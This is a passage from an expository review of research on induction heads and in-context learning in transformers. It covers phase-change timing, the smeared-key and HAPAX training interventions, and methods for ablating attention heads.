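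The researchers compared the model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. Most of the differences were on repeated tokens. "The Dursleys" occurs several times in the passage and takes up four tokens, the last of which is "leys". Once the name has appeared, the model can use the earlier occurrence to predict "leys", and its loss on this token fell sharply during the phase change.

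At the first "Mrs Potter", by contrast, the model's loss on "Potter" rose. Both earlier uses of "Mrs" come before "Dursley", so a model with working induction heads gives more probability to the "D" of "Dursley" and less to "Potter". This rise is more useful evidence than the earlier fall, because a model that had only become better at English should have improved on both tokens, whereas a new habit of copying predicts an improvement on one and a mistake on the other. Olsson and colleagues offer the passage as an anecdote, and it's a single paragraph, but the mistake is a fairly specific sign of copying.

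It also indicates copying in particular, which fits Şahin and colleagues' finding that the sudden rise depends on copyable tokens. The timing therefore links induction heads to the part of in-context learning they were already most likely to explain.

### Is the coincidence a cause?

Olsson and colleagues argue that two sharp transitions are unlikely to coincide by chance in dozens of models. They add that over 75 percent of the final score forms in the window, so one might naively attribute that share to induction heads. (That figure requires the score to start at 0.1 nats or less; if it starts at 0.15, the rise accounts for about 63 percent.) They then raise several objections to their own inference.

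The large models have only 14 or 15 checkpoints, which Olsson and colleagues saved at doubling intervals. For most of these models, the checkpoints nearest the transition are at about 1.1, 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one of those lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. Two events that both fall between neighbouring checkpoints look simultaneous, even if they were 2 billion tokens apart. The small models don't have this problem because they have a checkpoint every 50 steps, but the dispute is about the large models.

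A more serious objection is that induction heads and in-context learning may have a shared cause. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, so a model can form one only after it has learned to pass information between layers through the residual stream. That ability would make other multi-layer circuits possible too. If several kinds form at once, induction heads could be the easiest to detect even if other circuits produce most of the in-context learning. The one-layer models can't rule this out, because they can't form any of these circuits. The objection is stronger for larger models, which have more heads available to form such circuits.

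In a small enough model, researchers can check whether anything besides the suspected mechanism contributes. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs to label an item after reading a list of items and their labels. Under simplifying assumptions, such as weights that all start at zero, they proved that 19 numbers describe everything the model can learn. Only three of them grew large, and together these make up an induction head. When only these three were allowed to change, the loss fell in nearly the same way and slightly sooner, so the drop didn't depend on anything else the model was learning. However, the task only rewards looking up a label, so the experiment can't show what else a language model might be learning at the same time.

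The sharpness of the transition also needs careful interpretation because much of the argument depends on it. Two quantities that both rose slowly could easily do so for unrelated reasons. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training samples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training, even though the heads' scores jumped. Influential samples from earlier or later stages also worked better than random ones when moved into the window of the jump, and induction continued to develop when the researchers masked 95 percent of the samples in that window. The model seems to accumulate what it needs steadily, but the score reflects this only late.

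In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found an earlier sign of change inside a single head of Pythia 1B, a public model with a billion parameters. For the head that later became the model's strongest induction head, Xu measured roughly how many independent directions its output varied in. This number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. At 1.07 billion tokens, the head still gave the correct token only about 4 times as much attention as a typical other token, and at 6.3 billion it gave 172 times as much. The head's output had changed well before the head could do induction, so the point at which it formed depends partly on the test used.

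### What a flat score can hide

The last objection concerns the period after the phase change, when token-loss difference stays flat while the model's loss at the 50th token keeps falling. The same gain is probably harder to achieve from a lower loss, as in the comparison of small and large models, so the model may need new mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the transition than for the end of training, which in the large models comes fifty or a hundred times later. Yin and Steinhardt later found that function-vector heads appear after induction heads, so at least one other relevant mechanism develops while the score is flat.

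Which heads act as induction heads also changes during training. Besides Pythia 1B, Xu tracked OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which activates 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct token at least 50 times the baseline attention. In each model, the number of induction heads settled early, at between three and six. But only about a third of the heads that qualified either when induction first appeared or at the end of training qualified at both times. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165. OLMo gained induction heads and lost none.

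The new heads do the same job as the old ones, so this doesn't show that the model began learning from context in a new way. Xu found that old heads that had turned into detectors of repeated tokens still contributed to induction, although they no longer passed the test. But a researcher who identifies the important heads at the phase change can't assume that the same heads matter in the finished model, even when every summary statistic has stayed the same.

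### Predicting when induction heads appear

If the phase change is a regular event, its timing should be predictable before training. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences processed before each weight update) from 4 to 512, and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence) from 4 to 2,048. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and more than 95 percent of these short sequences contained no repeated pair of tokens to learn from.

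To date the emergence in each of the other models, the researchers plotted the best prefix-matching score over training and fitted three straight segments to it, for the initial flat stretch, the rise and the plateau. The joint between the first two is the emergence point. After adding six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they had 35 points and fitted a formula for the number of updates:

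$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Each update uses $B \times C$ tokens, so the number of training tokens at emergence is

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

All the Pythia models used a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048. $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000, $1{,}024^{0.63}$ is about 79 and $2{,}048^{0.38}$ is about 18, so their product is roughly 0.8 billion tokens. At 2.1 million tokens per update, that is about 390 updates. Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B fit this estimate well. The head that eventually became the model's top induction head showed no preference for the correct token after 256 updates and a slight one after 512. By 1,000 updates, the best head in the model was at 125 times the baseline.

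Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23 percent but raises the number of tokens by about 55 percent. Doubling the context cuts updates by about 35 percent and raises tokens by about 30 percent. A date such as "2.5 billion tokens" therefore depends partly on the training set-up, and comparing dates between models with different set-ups can mislead.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of .986 between predicted and observed tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both quantities contain $B \times C$, which varied greatly between models. Predicting the number of updates is a harder test. When the researchers fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, it explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation, which is still very good. The exponents are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. A fit to six configurations,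 each trained from three random starting points, gave an exponent of 0.47 for the batch size instead of 0.37, which lowers the Pythia prediction from 390 updates to about 330.

Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads form, but the estimate is uncertain enough that a model ten times larger could form them up to a quarter sooner or a third later. The six Pythia models are a fair test of size because they differ in little else, but they all use the same batch size and context size. Nobody has yet checked whether the exponents hold in models above 350 million parameters.

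The formula also does poorly on the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which started the discussion. These models had contexts of 8,192 tokens and batches of about 128 sequences, so the formula puts the phase change at about 0.4 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues observed it at 1 to 3 billion. This doesn't cleanly refute the formula, because those contexts were four times longer than any in the fit, and the learning-rate schedule and treatment of positions also differed. But the constant probably depends on more than batch and context size.

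Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads emerge after fewer updates when contexts are longer, but in the minimal theoretical model of Muşat and colleagues, the time until one emerges grows with the square of the context length. The results probably differ because a longer context in natural text gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from, while each sequence in the minimal task has one question at the end, so a longer list only adds wrong answers to choose from.

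For the wider hypothesis, the formula strengthens the idea that small and large models go through the same event, and it shows how to move that event deliberately. It doesn't show that in-context learning depends on the event. Aoyama and colleagues measured only the heads' scores and the models' recall of repeated random tokens, so their results leave open whether token-loss difference or few-shot accuracy would shift by the same amount.

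Few public models allow anyone to find out. Aoyama and colleagues judged Pythia to be the only family with early enough checkpoints. The models that Xu studied show the problem:

| Model | Tokens at earliest public checkpoint | Tokens at first sampled checkpoint with three or more induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 6 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 23 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 20 billion |

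OLMoE already had at least five induction heads at its first public checkpoint, so the public checkpoints don't capture its phase change. The dates in the last column are upper limits, since Xu sampled only about ten checkpoints per model. Even so, OLMo looks late, because it used about as many tokens per update as Pythia and the formula would put its first induction heads before a billion tokens. Xu's strict threshold may explain some of the gap between the formula and the observed date.

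### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning appeared early in training and persisted in Olsson and colleagues' language models, but it can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled images, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the context. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so memorising the labels in its weights would work equally well.

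Two tests distinguished these strategies. The first showed the model four images of each of two characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so memorised labels were useless and guessing would score 50 percent. In the second, the character to be labelled didn't appear in the context, so the model had to rely on memory.

In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded away, while accuracy on the memory test slowly rose. The training loss fell throughout. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, which made the ability look stable. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps.

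Deeper models did not keep the ability longer. More kinds of character slowed the decline, as did a moderately uneven distribution in which some characters were common and many were rare. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline altogether, at least for as long as the researchers trained the models. The penalty worked when they applied it only to the MLP layers or only to the image encoder, but not when they applied it only to attention. Since other work suggests that MLP layers store memorised facts, this points to competition in which memory gradually displaces the use of context.

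It is less clear why memorising eventually replaces in-context learning, since copying from the context already solved the training task. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never matches the query to an earlier example perfectly, which leaves a small error that memorising can remove. A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), gives this some support. When the examples in the context matched the query's own example, the other strategy lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted. The follow-up also found that the two strategies cooperate as well as compete, which helps to explain why in-context learning emerges even though it later fades.

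Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, and there are reasons to expect less fading in them. Natural language has many words, most of them rare, and both properties slowed the decline in their experiments. More importantly, a text may introduce an invented name that the model could not have memorised, whereas the model in the image task could eventually memorise every label it needed in training.

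The experiments still show that results from one checkpoint may not hold at another. These models would have appeared to learn in context if tested near the peak but not if tested much later, and the training loss would not have revealed the change. Similarly, a finished model that shows no in-context learning may have had it earlier in training, and induction heads found at the phase change may not be what the model relies on a trillion tokens later.

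## Changing the architecture or the training

Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training, but both might depend on something else that the model learns at the same time. Researchers can test this by changing something that should affect induction heads, keeping the rest of the training the same, and seeing whether in-context learning changes too. If it does, a shared cause can explain the result only if the intervention also altered that cause, so researchers mainly need to check whether the experiment changed more than they intended. The competing hypotheses should also predict different results, and researchers should work out those predictions beforehand, because almost any result is easy to explain afterward.

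### Making induction easier

Ordinary one-layer models never go through the phase change, which is what one would expect if induction heads cause it. Olsson and colleagues considered this weak evidence, since one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in all sorts of ways, and looked for a smaller change to make. An induction head needs a second layer only because its keys must depend on the token before the attended one. They built this dependence into the keys themselves and called the result a "smeared key" architecture. If $k_j^h$ is the key that head $h$ normally computes at position $j$, the modified model uses

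$$\tilde k_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is one extra number per head, learned in training, and the function $\sigma$ converts it into a weight between 0 and 1. The first token of a text keeps its ordinary key.

In the earlier example, "Michael" is at positions 10 and 40 and "Jordan" is at position 11. With smeared keys, the attention score becomes

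$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\big(\sigma x_j + (1-\sigma)\,x_{j-1}\big)$$

and the key at position 11 contains "Michael" as well as "Jordan". A head that favours identical tokens, with $\sigma$ close to 0, will attend to position 11 and copy "Jordan", because the smearing leaves the copied information alone. With $\sigma$ at one half, the head would attend just as strongly to position 10, so good induction requires a low value. The theorem of Sanford and colleagues does not rule this out, since it concerns standard attention, in which each key is computed from a single position.

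Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, they expected some of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time. The shared-cause hypothesis implies that if most of the improvement comes from other circuits that combine heads across layers, a one-layer model should gain little from smeared keys, because it has no second layer.

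With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through the phase change, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than an ordinary model with the same training. This is good evidence against the shared-cause hypothesis in very small models, because the improvement appeared even in a one-layer model, where composition between layers is impossible. It isn't conclusive, because smeared keys help any head that selects tokens by what came before them. For example, a head that attends to whatever followed a title such as "Mr" would benefit without doing induction.

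Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence from this experiment as medium for small models and weak for large ones. The paper's main text mentions an earlier transition in "two-layer and larger" models, but its description of the smeared-key models lists only one-layer and two-layer versions. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. A larger model could have other mechanisms, or could rely on different ones later in training. They also measured the gain only by token-loss difference, so the experiment did not test few-shot learning.

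### Making induction useless

The opposite experiment is to prevent induction and see what the model can still learn. Şahin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) found induction surprisingly hard to prevent by acting on the attention heads. They first added a penalty to the loss for any attention that matched the induction pattern. When they measured the pattern on separate strings of random tokens, the model learned to avoid it on those strings but kept copying in ordinary text. When they measured it on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still repeat random strings because it had learned to read the information from the position next to the usual one.

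They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced about three times as many induction heads as normal training. When they also reset the optimiser's record of past updates for those heads, training stalled. The models learned to copy in some way as long as copying reduced the loss. These failures also show that a model can have a low prefix-matching score and still copy perfectly well.

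Şahin and colleagues therefore removed the reward for copying. They called their method HAPAX, after the linguists' term *hapax legomenon* for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads its training text unchanged, but some tokens do not count towards its loss. HAPAX masks the token at position $j$ if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair, that is, if for some earlier position $i$

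$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j)$$

In the sentence "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", with one token per word, HAPAX masks the second "cat" because it follows "the", as the first one did. The second and third "the" still count toward the loss. Each follows a word that "the" had not followed before, so induction could not have predicted them. "Dog" and "ran" also count, because an induction head would wrongly predict "cat" and "saw" in their places.

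HAPAX masks a token whenever copying would predict it correctly, so copying is always wrong at the positions that count toward the loss. This trains the model not to copy, in addition to removing an incentive to copy, and it affects how one should interpret some of the results.

The main comparison is between two models with a billion parameters, one trained normally and one with HAPAX. Both used the settings of the Pythia models and read 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. HAPAX masked 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7 percent. A model that learns from nearly a third fewer tokens might copy worse for that reason alone, so the researchers also trained a control in which they masked the same number of positions in each context at random. They ran the control for the first 5,000 of 19,900 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, which covers the period when copying normally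 develops.

| At step 5,000 | Random strings completed | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

By the end of training, the HAPAX model completed 66 percent fewer random strings than the normal one. Masking tokens at random made almost no difference, so the drop in copying came from which tokens HAPAX masked. The HAPAX model also did worse on tasks whose answer is in the prompt. When asked to pick the first of three listed words, the normal model was right 94.9 percent of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1 percent, which is worse than picking one at random.

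### Few-shot learning without copying

The HAPAX model did not fail at abstractive tasks, whose answer is not in the prompt, as it should have if the circuits that form in the phase change were necessary for in-context learning in general. With five freely chosen examples, its average accuracy on the 34 abstractive tasks was 19.5 percent, against 20.6 percent for the normal model. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1 percent and the normal model 15.1 percent.

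| Tasks | Normal, free choice | HAPAX, free choice | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classification and multiple choice (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

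The 7-point lead with the answer excluded probably exaggerates how well the HAPAX model learns from examples. HAPAX trains a model to avoid tokens that followed the current token earlier, and in this test the answers in the examples are always wrong. When all five examples carry the wrong label, a model can get most answers right by avoiding that label, without using the review. For example, a 2.8-billion-parameter HAPAX model labelled 86.7 percent of reviews correctly as positive or negative with the answer excluded, but only 28.8 percent with free choice.

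The fairest comparison is on tasks where nearly every question has its own answer, since excluding the answer then changes little. On most of these, the HAPAX model did at least as well as the normal one, though it was clearly worse at capitalizing whole words (59.0 percent against 78.2). It formed 76.6 percent of plurals correctly, against 63.9 percent, and named 42.3 percent of capital cities, against 29.6 percent. Some of this lead may come from not repeating an earlier answer, so the results establish that few-shot learning survived in HAPAX but not that it improved. On most tasks, accuracy also rose between one example and five, so the model was using the examples and not only what it had learned in training.

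Şahin and colleagues also trained two more pairs of models from different random starting points. In the normal models, token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600, or about 3.4 billion tokens. Accuracy on abstractive tasks with the answer excluded stayed below 3 percent until step 3,000, or about 6.3 billion tokens, and then rose at about the same time in the normal and HAPAX models. Even in normal training, this kind of learning came well after the phase change. The HAPAX models learned these tasks without going through the phase change, so the order seen in normal training does not mean that the phase change is a necessary first step.

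### The measure and the heads under HAPAX

In the HAPAX models, token-loss difference stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning the models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. This is roughly what one would expect, because copyable tokens are more common later in a text and these models predict them badly. By this measure, which is the usual one, the models had no in-context learning, although they could learn new tasks from examples.

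Şahin and colleagues then computed the measure only on texts where induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden rise disappeared from the normal model's curve, and the difference between the two models was no longer statistically significant. Both models still predicted the 500th token better than the 50th, but this advantage developed gradually. Selecting texts this way may affect the size of the advantage, since a token that repeats no pair from the previous 499 tokens is likely to be less predictable than one that repeats no pair from the previous 49. But the selection seems unlikely to have removed a sudden jump if the jump was present in tokens of every kind.

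HAPAX weakened induction heads but did not eliminate them. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 percent, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model only one did, and it took about 1,800 steps. In the two extra pairs of models, 8 and 9 heads passed 80 percent with normal training, compared with 1 and 2 with HAPAX. The heads that still attended to the right token often didn't copy it. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the correct token in the HAPAX model, compared with two in the normal one.

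Some prefix matching survived even when it was of no use for copying. Şahin and colleagues suggest that models also learn previous-token heads for other purposes, such as joining pieces of words, and that later heads can then use the information. To test this, they took the output of an early layer with a strong previous-token head from the normal model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded were among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training, so part of the remaining prefix matching may come from the random starting weights.

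Function-vector heads also developed under HAPAX and remained important for abstractive tasks. This plausibly explains how the ability survived, and it fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that these heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy.

### Limits of the HAPAX experiment

The main results come from a single random seed. The two extra pairs agree with them, but they ran on different hardware with a different number format, so they are not exact replications. The pair with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 52.4 billion tokens, shows the same pattern, with 25.2 percent for HAPAX and 23.0 percent for normal training when the researchers chose examples freely. All of these models are small by 2026 standards and poor at many of the tasks. Larger models could learn to do harder tasks in ways that depend more on induction.

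The random-mask control also ended at step 5,000, when the models had barely begun to learn the abstractive tasks, so it cannot be used for those tasks. It can explain why copying failed, but the final few-shot scores have no matching control.

A more important limit is that HAPAX does not test the strong form of the induction hypothesis, which relies on a looser circuit that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones. In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", such a circuit could match Egypt with the other countries and use their capitals to predict "Cairo". HAPAX would not discourage this, because "Cairo" does not appear earlier in the prompt.

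Şahin and colleagues trained a stricter version that also masks a token when it and its predecessor are merely similar to an earlier pair. Two tokens counted as similar if the cosine similarity of their input vectors exceeded 0.3, a low threshold that resulted in 52.5 percent of the text being masked. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9 percent when examples were chosen freely and 12.8 percent when the answer was excluded. Translation accuracy rose from 4.3 percent in the normal model to 7.9 percent, but accuracy on most other groups of tasks fell when examples were chosen freely.

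This drop could mean that approximate matching matters, which would support the strong form of the hypothesis. It could equally come from training on less than half of the tokens, since the stricter version had no random-mask control. Şahin and colleagues note that the heavier masking may also remove useful signals unrelated to copying. The experiment therefore does not settle whether the strong form is correct.

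### Changing what the model reads

HAPAX follows earlier experiments on training data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked why language models learn in context without being trained specifically to do so. They used the image-labelling task that Singh and colleagues later adopted, and varied the share of "bursty" sequences, in which the character to be labelled also appears among the examples. In the other sequences, the characters were random, so the examples rarely helped.

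As the number of bursty sequences in the training data increased, the model got better at learning from context and worse at remembering labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. So did giving a character several possible labels that changed from one sequence to the next, or using more varied handwriting. Each of these changes makes memorising the labels harder or less useful.

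Models trained on equally common characters could not both memorise characters and use the context for new ones well. Chan and colleagues then made some characters much more common than others, with the frequency of the character at rank $x$ proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ near 1, roughly its value for words in natural language, the model memorised the most common characters and used the context for new ones. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, never did better than chance at learning from context, even with the same number of parameters and the same data. Both the data and the architecture therefore matter. However, the task is extractive, meaning that the answer is always one of the labels in the context, so the experiment is more informative about how models learn to look things up than about how they learn tasks like naming capitals, where the answer isn't in the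 context.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for something in natural text that resembles a list of solved examples. They proposed pairs of phrases that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and, later in the same text, "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained a small model for one step on the first phrase and checked whether it then predicted the end of the second phrase better. If $c$ and $x$ are the beginning and last token of the second phrase, and the step changes the weights from $w$ to $w'$, the strength of the pair is

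$$\log p(x \mid c;\, w') - \log p(x \mid c;\, w)$$

The researchers replaced the last token of the second phrase in the strongest pairs with a random one. They then continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text and tested them on nine tasks with 64 to 128 examples per prompt. Accuracy above the level of guessing fell by an average of 51.1 percent relative to training on clean text. Replacing the same number of tokens at random positions lowered it by only 1.5 percent. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on each task instead of prompting them with examples, both kinds of replacement led to about the same accuracy. The models could still do the tasks but had become worse at learning them from a prompt.

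To separate the effect of these pairs from that of plain repetition, Chen and colleagues reran the experiment without altering any pair of phrases that ended in the same two tokens. Accuracy still fell by 37.9 percent when they disrupted the remaining, looser patterns. HAPAX ran a complementary test, removing the training signal from exact repetition while leaving most other patterns in place, and few-shot learning mostly remained intact.

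The GPT-2 experiment started with models that had already learned to use examples, so it shows how models can lose this ability but not how they first develop it. The random tokens also appeared exactly where a pattern should have continued, which may have trained the models to ignore patterns. The drop in accuracy was also smaller in larger models. Average accuracy above guessing fell from 34.8 to 16.7 points in the model with 345 million parameters, and from 38.7 to 24.0 in the one with 1.6 billion.

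### More induction without more learning

Other researchers have tried to strengthen induction heads through the data. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed strings of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. The copy was exact in one set of models, reversed in another, and exact or reversed at random in a third. At the start of training, a string came before about half of the ordinary passages, and this share fell steadily to zero. Every model of a given size was trained with the same amount of computation, so the strings replaced some natural text.

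The strings increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve few-shot learning. Among the billion-parameter models, the best one with added strings, trained on both kinds of copy, averaged 24.3 percent on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 percent for the model trained only on natural text. Differences are hard to detect when scores are this low. On 19 simpler tasks, however, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. Removing the strongest induction heads also did the most harm to models trained only on natural text, which suggests that the added strings had produced induction heads the models depended on less. Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can become more visible even if the model doesn't need it more.

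*Mechanistic Data Attribution* points the other way. The study estimates how much each training sample contributes to a particular head, using a method called influence functions. If $L(z)$ is the loss on sample $z$, $f$ measures how well the head does its job, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, the estimate is

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla f$$

with the gradients taken only over the head's own weights. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, often code, XML or LaTeX. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, removing up to a tenth of the samples, chosen for their influence, delayed induction heads. Duplicating them made the heads form sooner, while changes to random samples had almost no effect. In either case the heads eventually reached similar scores, so these samples affected the speed of the process more than its outcome.

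In-context learning improved when induction heads formed faster and got worse when they formed more slowly, which the study presents as causal evidence for the induction hypothesis. But the study influenced the heads only indirectly, by changing the training data. XML files contain exact repetitions, which train induction heads, and also many lines that share a template but differ in content, the kind of parallel structure that Chen and colleagues linked to few-shot learning. Adding or removing such files could therefore affect induction heads and few-shot learning separately.

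Finer control is possible in very small models. Şahin and colleagues cite work by George Wang and Daniel Murfet, who could speed up, delay or prevent induction heads in a model with 3 million parameters by changing how much individual tokens counted in training. HAPAX uses the same method at a much larger scale, but its purpose is to find out what else changes when induction is weak.

### How both results can hold

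The smeared-key and HAPAX experiments give consistent results on token-loss difference, the measure they share, though they seem to conflict on how much induction heads matter. When Olsson and colleagues made induction easier, token-loss difference rose earlier, or rose in a model where it normally would not. The rise disappeared when Şahin and colleagues made copying useless. Together, these results are good evidence that induction causes the sudden rise, at least in models of this size.

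The apparent conflict comes from few-shot tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, which only the HAPAX experiment tested. Models with one or two layers would probably have been too weak for these tasks anyway. Smearing the keys in a larger model would be a useful test. If accuracy on these tasks rose earlier along with copying, that would be evidence of a link that the HAPAX experiment did not break. If only copying came earlier, the two abilities would look largely separate.

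Heads that match similar tokens could still cause abstractive learning, since HAPAX did not prevent them from developing. But they would have to develop gradually and after the usual time of the phase change, in models with few strong induction heads. The coincidence in timing that first suggested the hypothesis would then no longer support this part of it.

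## Removing attention heads from models with open weights

HAPAX showed that models with few strong induction heads can learn tasks from examples, but an ordinary model might still use its induction heads for this. Ablation, which means removing heads and retesting the model, can show which heads a trained model relies on.

Ablation requires access to a model's internal computations, which outsiders don't have for closed commercial models. They must therefore infer how those models learn in context from answers to prompts and from what researchers know about similar models. Ablating open models is a useful check on these inferences. If many open transformers keep most of their few-shot accuracy without their induction heads, there is little reason to assume that a closed transformer depends on them. Finding that open transformers do depend on these heads would give weaker support for the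 claim that a closed one does too, because it could still work differently.

### Choosing how to remove a head

An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream at every position, and a researcher who removes the head must choose a replacement for that vector. The simplest choice is zero, but this can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the head's function. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector in every text. Later layers adapt to that vector during training. A neuron in an MLP block might respond only to inputs above 5 and always get 2 of that from the head. Without the head, some inputs that should exceed 5 no longer do, and the neuron fails to respond. The head then appears important even though it carried almost no information about the text.

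Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the head's output with its average, which removes only the part that varies. The result then depends on which texts are used to compute the average. If they are all prompts for the same task, the average may still contain the information that identifies the task, and the test will then understate the importance of a head that carries it. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, setting a group of helpful heads to zero lowered accuracy in all six settings, but replacing their outputs with the task average lowered it in only three.

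A third option is to replace the head's output with that of another head chosen at random. This gives later layers a realistic vector with the wrong information, which can do more harm than giving them none. Yin and Steinhardt tried all three methods and got similar results. The names of the methods are not fully standard. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses "zero" and "mean" ablation for changes to a head's attention scores rather than its output. A head whose scores are all equal attends evenly to the whole text, so it still passes on a blend of it.

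Removing a head can also change where later heads attend. A full ablation allows this change. For a pattern-preserving ablation, Olsson and colleagues ran the model once to record every attention pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the patterns fixed at their recorded values. The choice matters most for the previous-token head in an induction circuit, because its output determines where the induction head attends. Fully ablating the previous-token head breaks induction, but a pattern-preserving ablation makes it look unimportant because the induction head still attends to the right token.

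Full ablation has the opposite problem, since the drop in accuracy after removing one head can come from the failure of another. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching" heads, whose removal sharply reduced several models' accuracy at predicting structured sequences. Removing the same number of other heads reduced accuracy much less. But removing the context matching heads also made the induction heads attend less accurately, so part of the drop may have come from the induction heads, which were still in place.

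Researchers must also choose between removing one head and removing many. If two heads do the same job, the model can lose either without much effect, so testing them one at a time makes both look useless. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing one induction head from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B barely affected the model's ability to detect patterns, while removing more than three effectively disabled that ability. Removing a group avoids this problem but leaves each head's contribution unclear.

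Since removing almost any large set of heads does some harm, researchers compare the effect of removing induction heads with that of removing random heads. If the random set happens to include induction heads, the difference shrinks, so *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* drew its random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores.

### The small models of 2022

Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from their small models while preserving attention patterns, and tested each removal on 10,000 texts at every checkpoint. From the start of the phase change to the end of training, almost all of the token-loss difference in attention-only models came from induction heads.

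Attention-only models suit this test well because their output, apart from a final rescaling, is a sum over separate paths. The only path that bypasses the attention heads depends on the current token alone, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. If the attention patterns are held fixed, removing a head subtracts only the paths that pass through it.

The researchers also compared each removal with the phase change itself. Let $b$ be the change in a model's losses on 10,000 tokens from the start of the phase change to its end, and $d_h$ the change in those losses when head $h$ is missing. They computed

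$$\frac{b \cdot d_h}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

which is negative when removing the head undoes what the phase change did. It was negative for induction heads. This is better evidence than the token-loss difference alone, because it shows that the damage fell on the tokens that had improved.

Removing most other heads raised the token-loss difference, for the reason given earlier: a model with poorer general knowledge of language has more to gain from context. More generally, if removing a head increases the loss at token $t$ by $e_t$, the token-loss difference changes by

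$$e_{50} - e_{500}$$

If removing a head does equal harm at both positions, the score doesn't change, however important the head is. Because some contributions are negative, the heads' separate effects don't necessarily add up to the model's total.

In models with MLP blocks, Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence only suggestive. Removing a head can disable neurons by shifting their usual input, which makes the head look more important than it is. An MLP mechanism might also use two heads but work reasonably well with one, which would make both look less important than they are. The researchers also could not explain two of their results. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect to removing the others, and in the four-layer model the effects stood out much less clearly.

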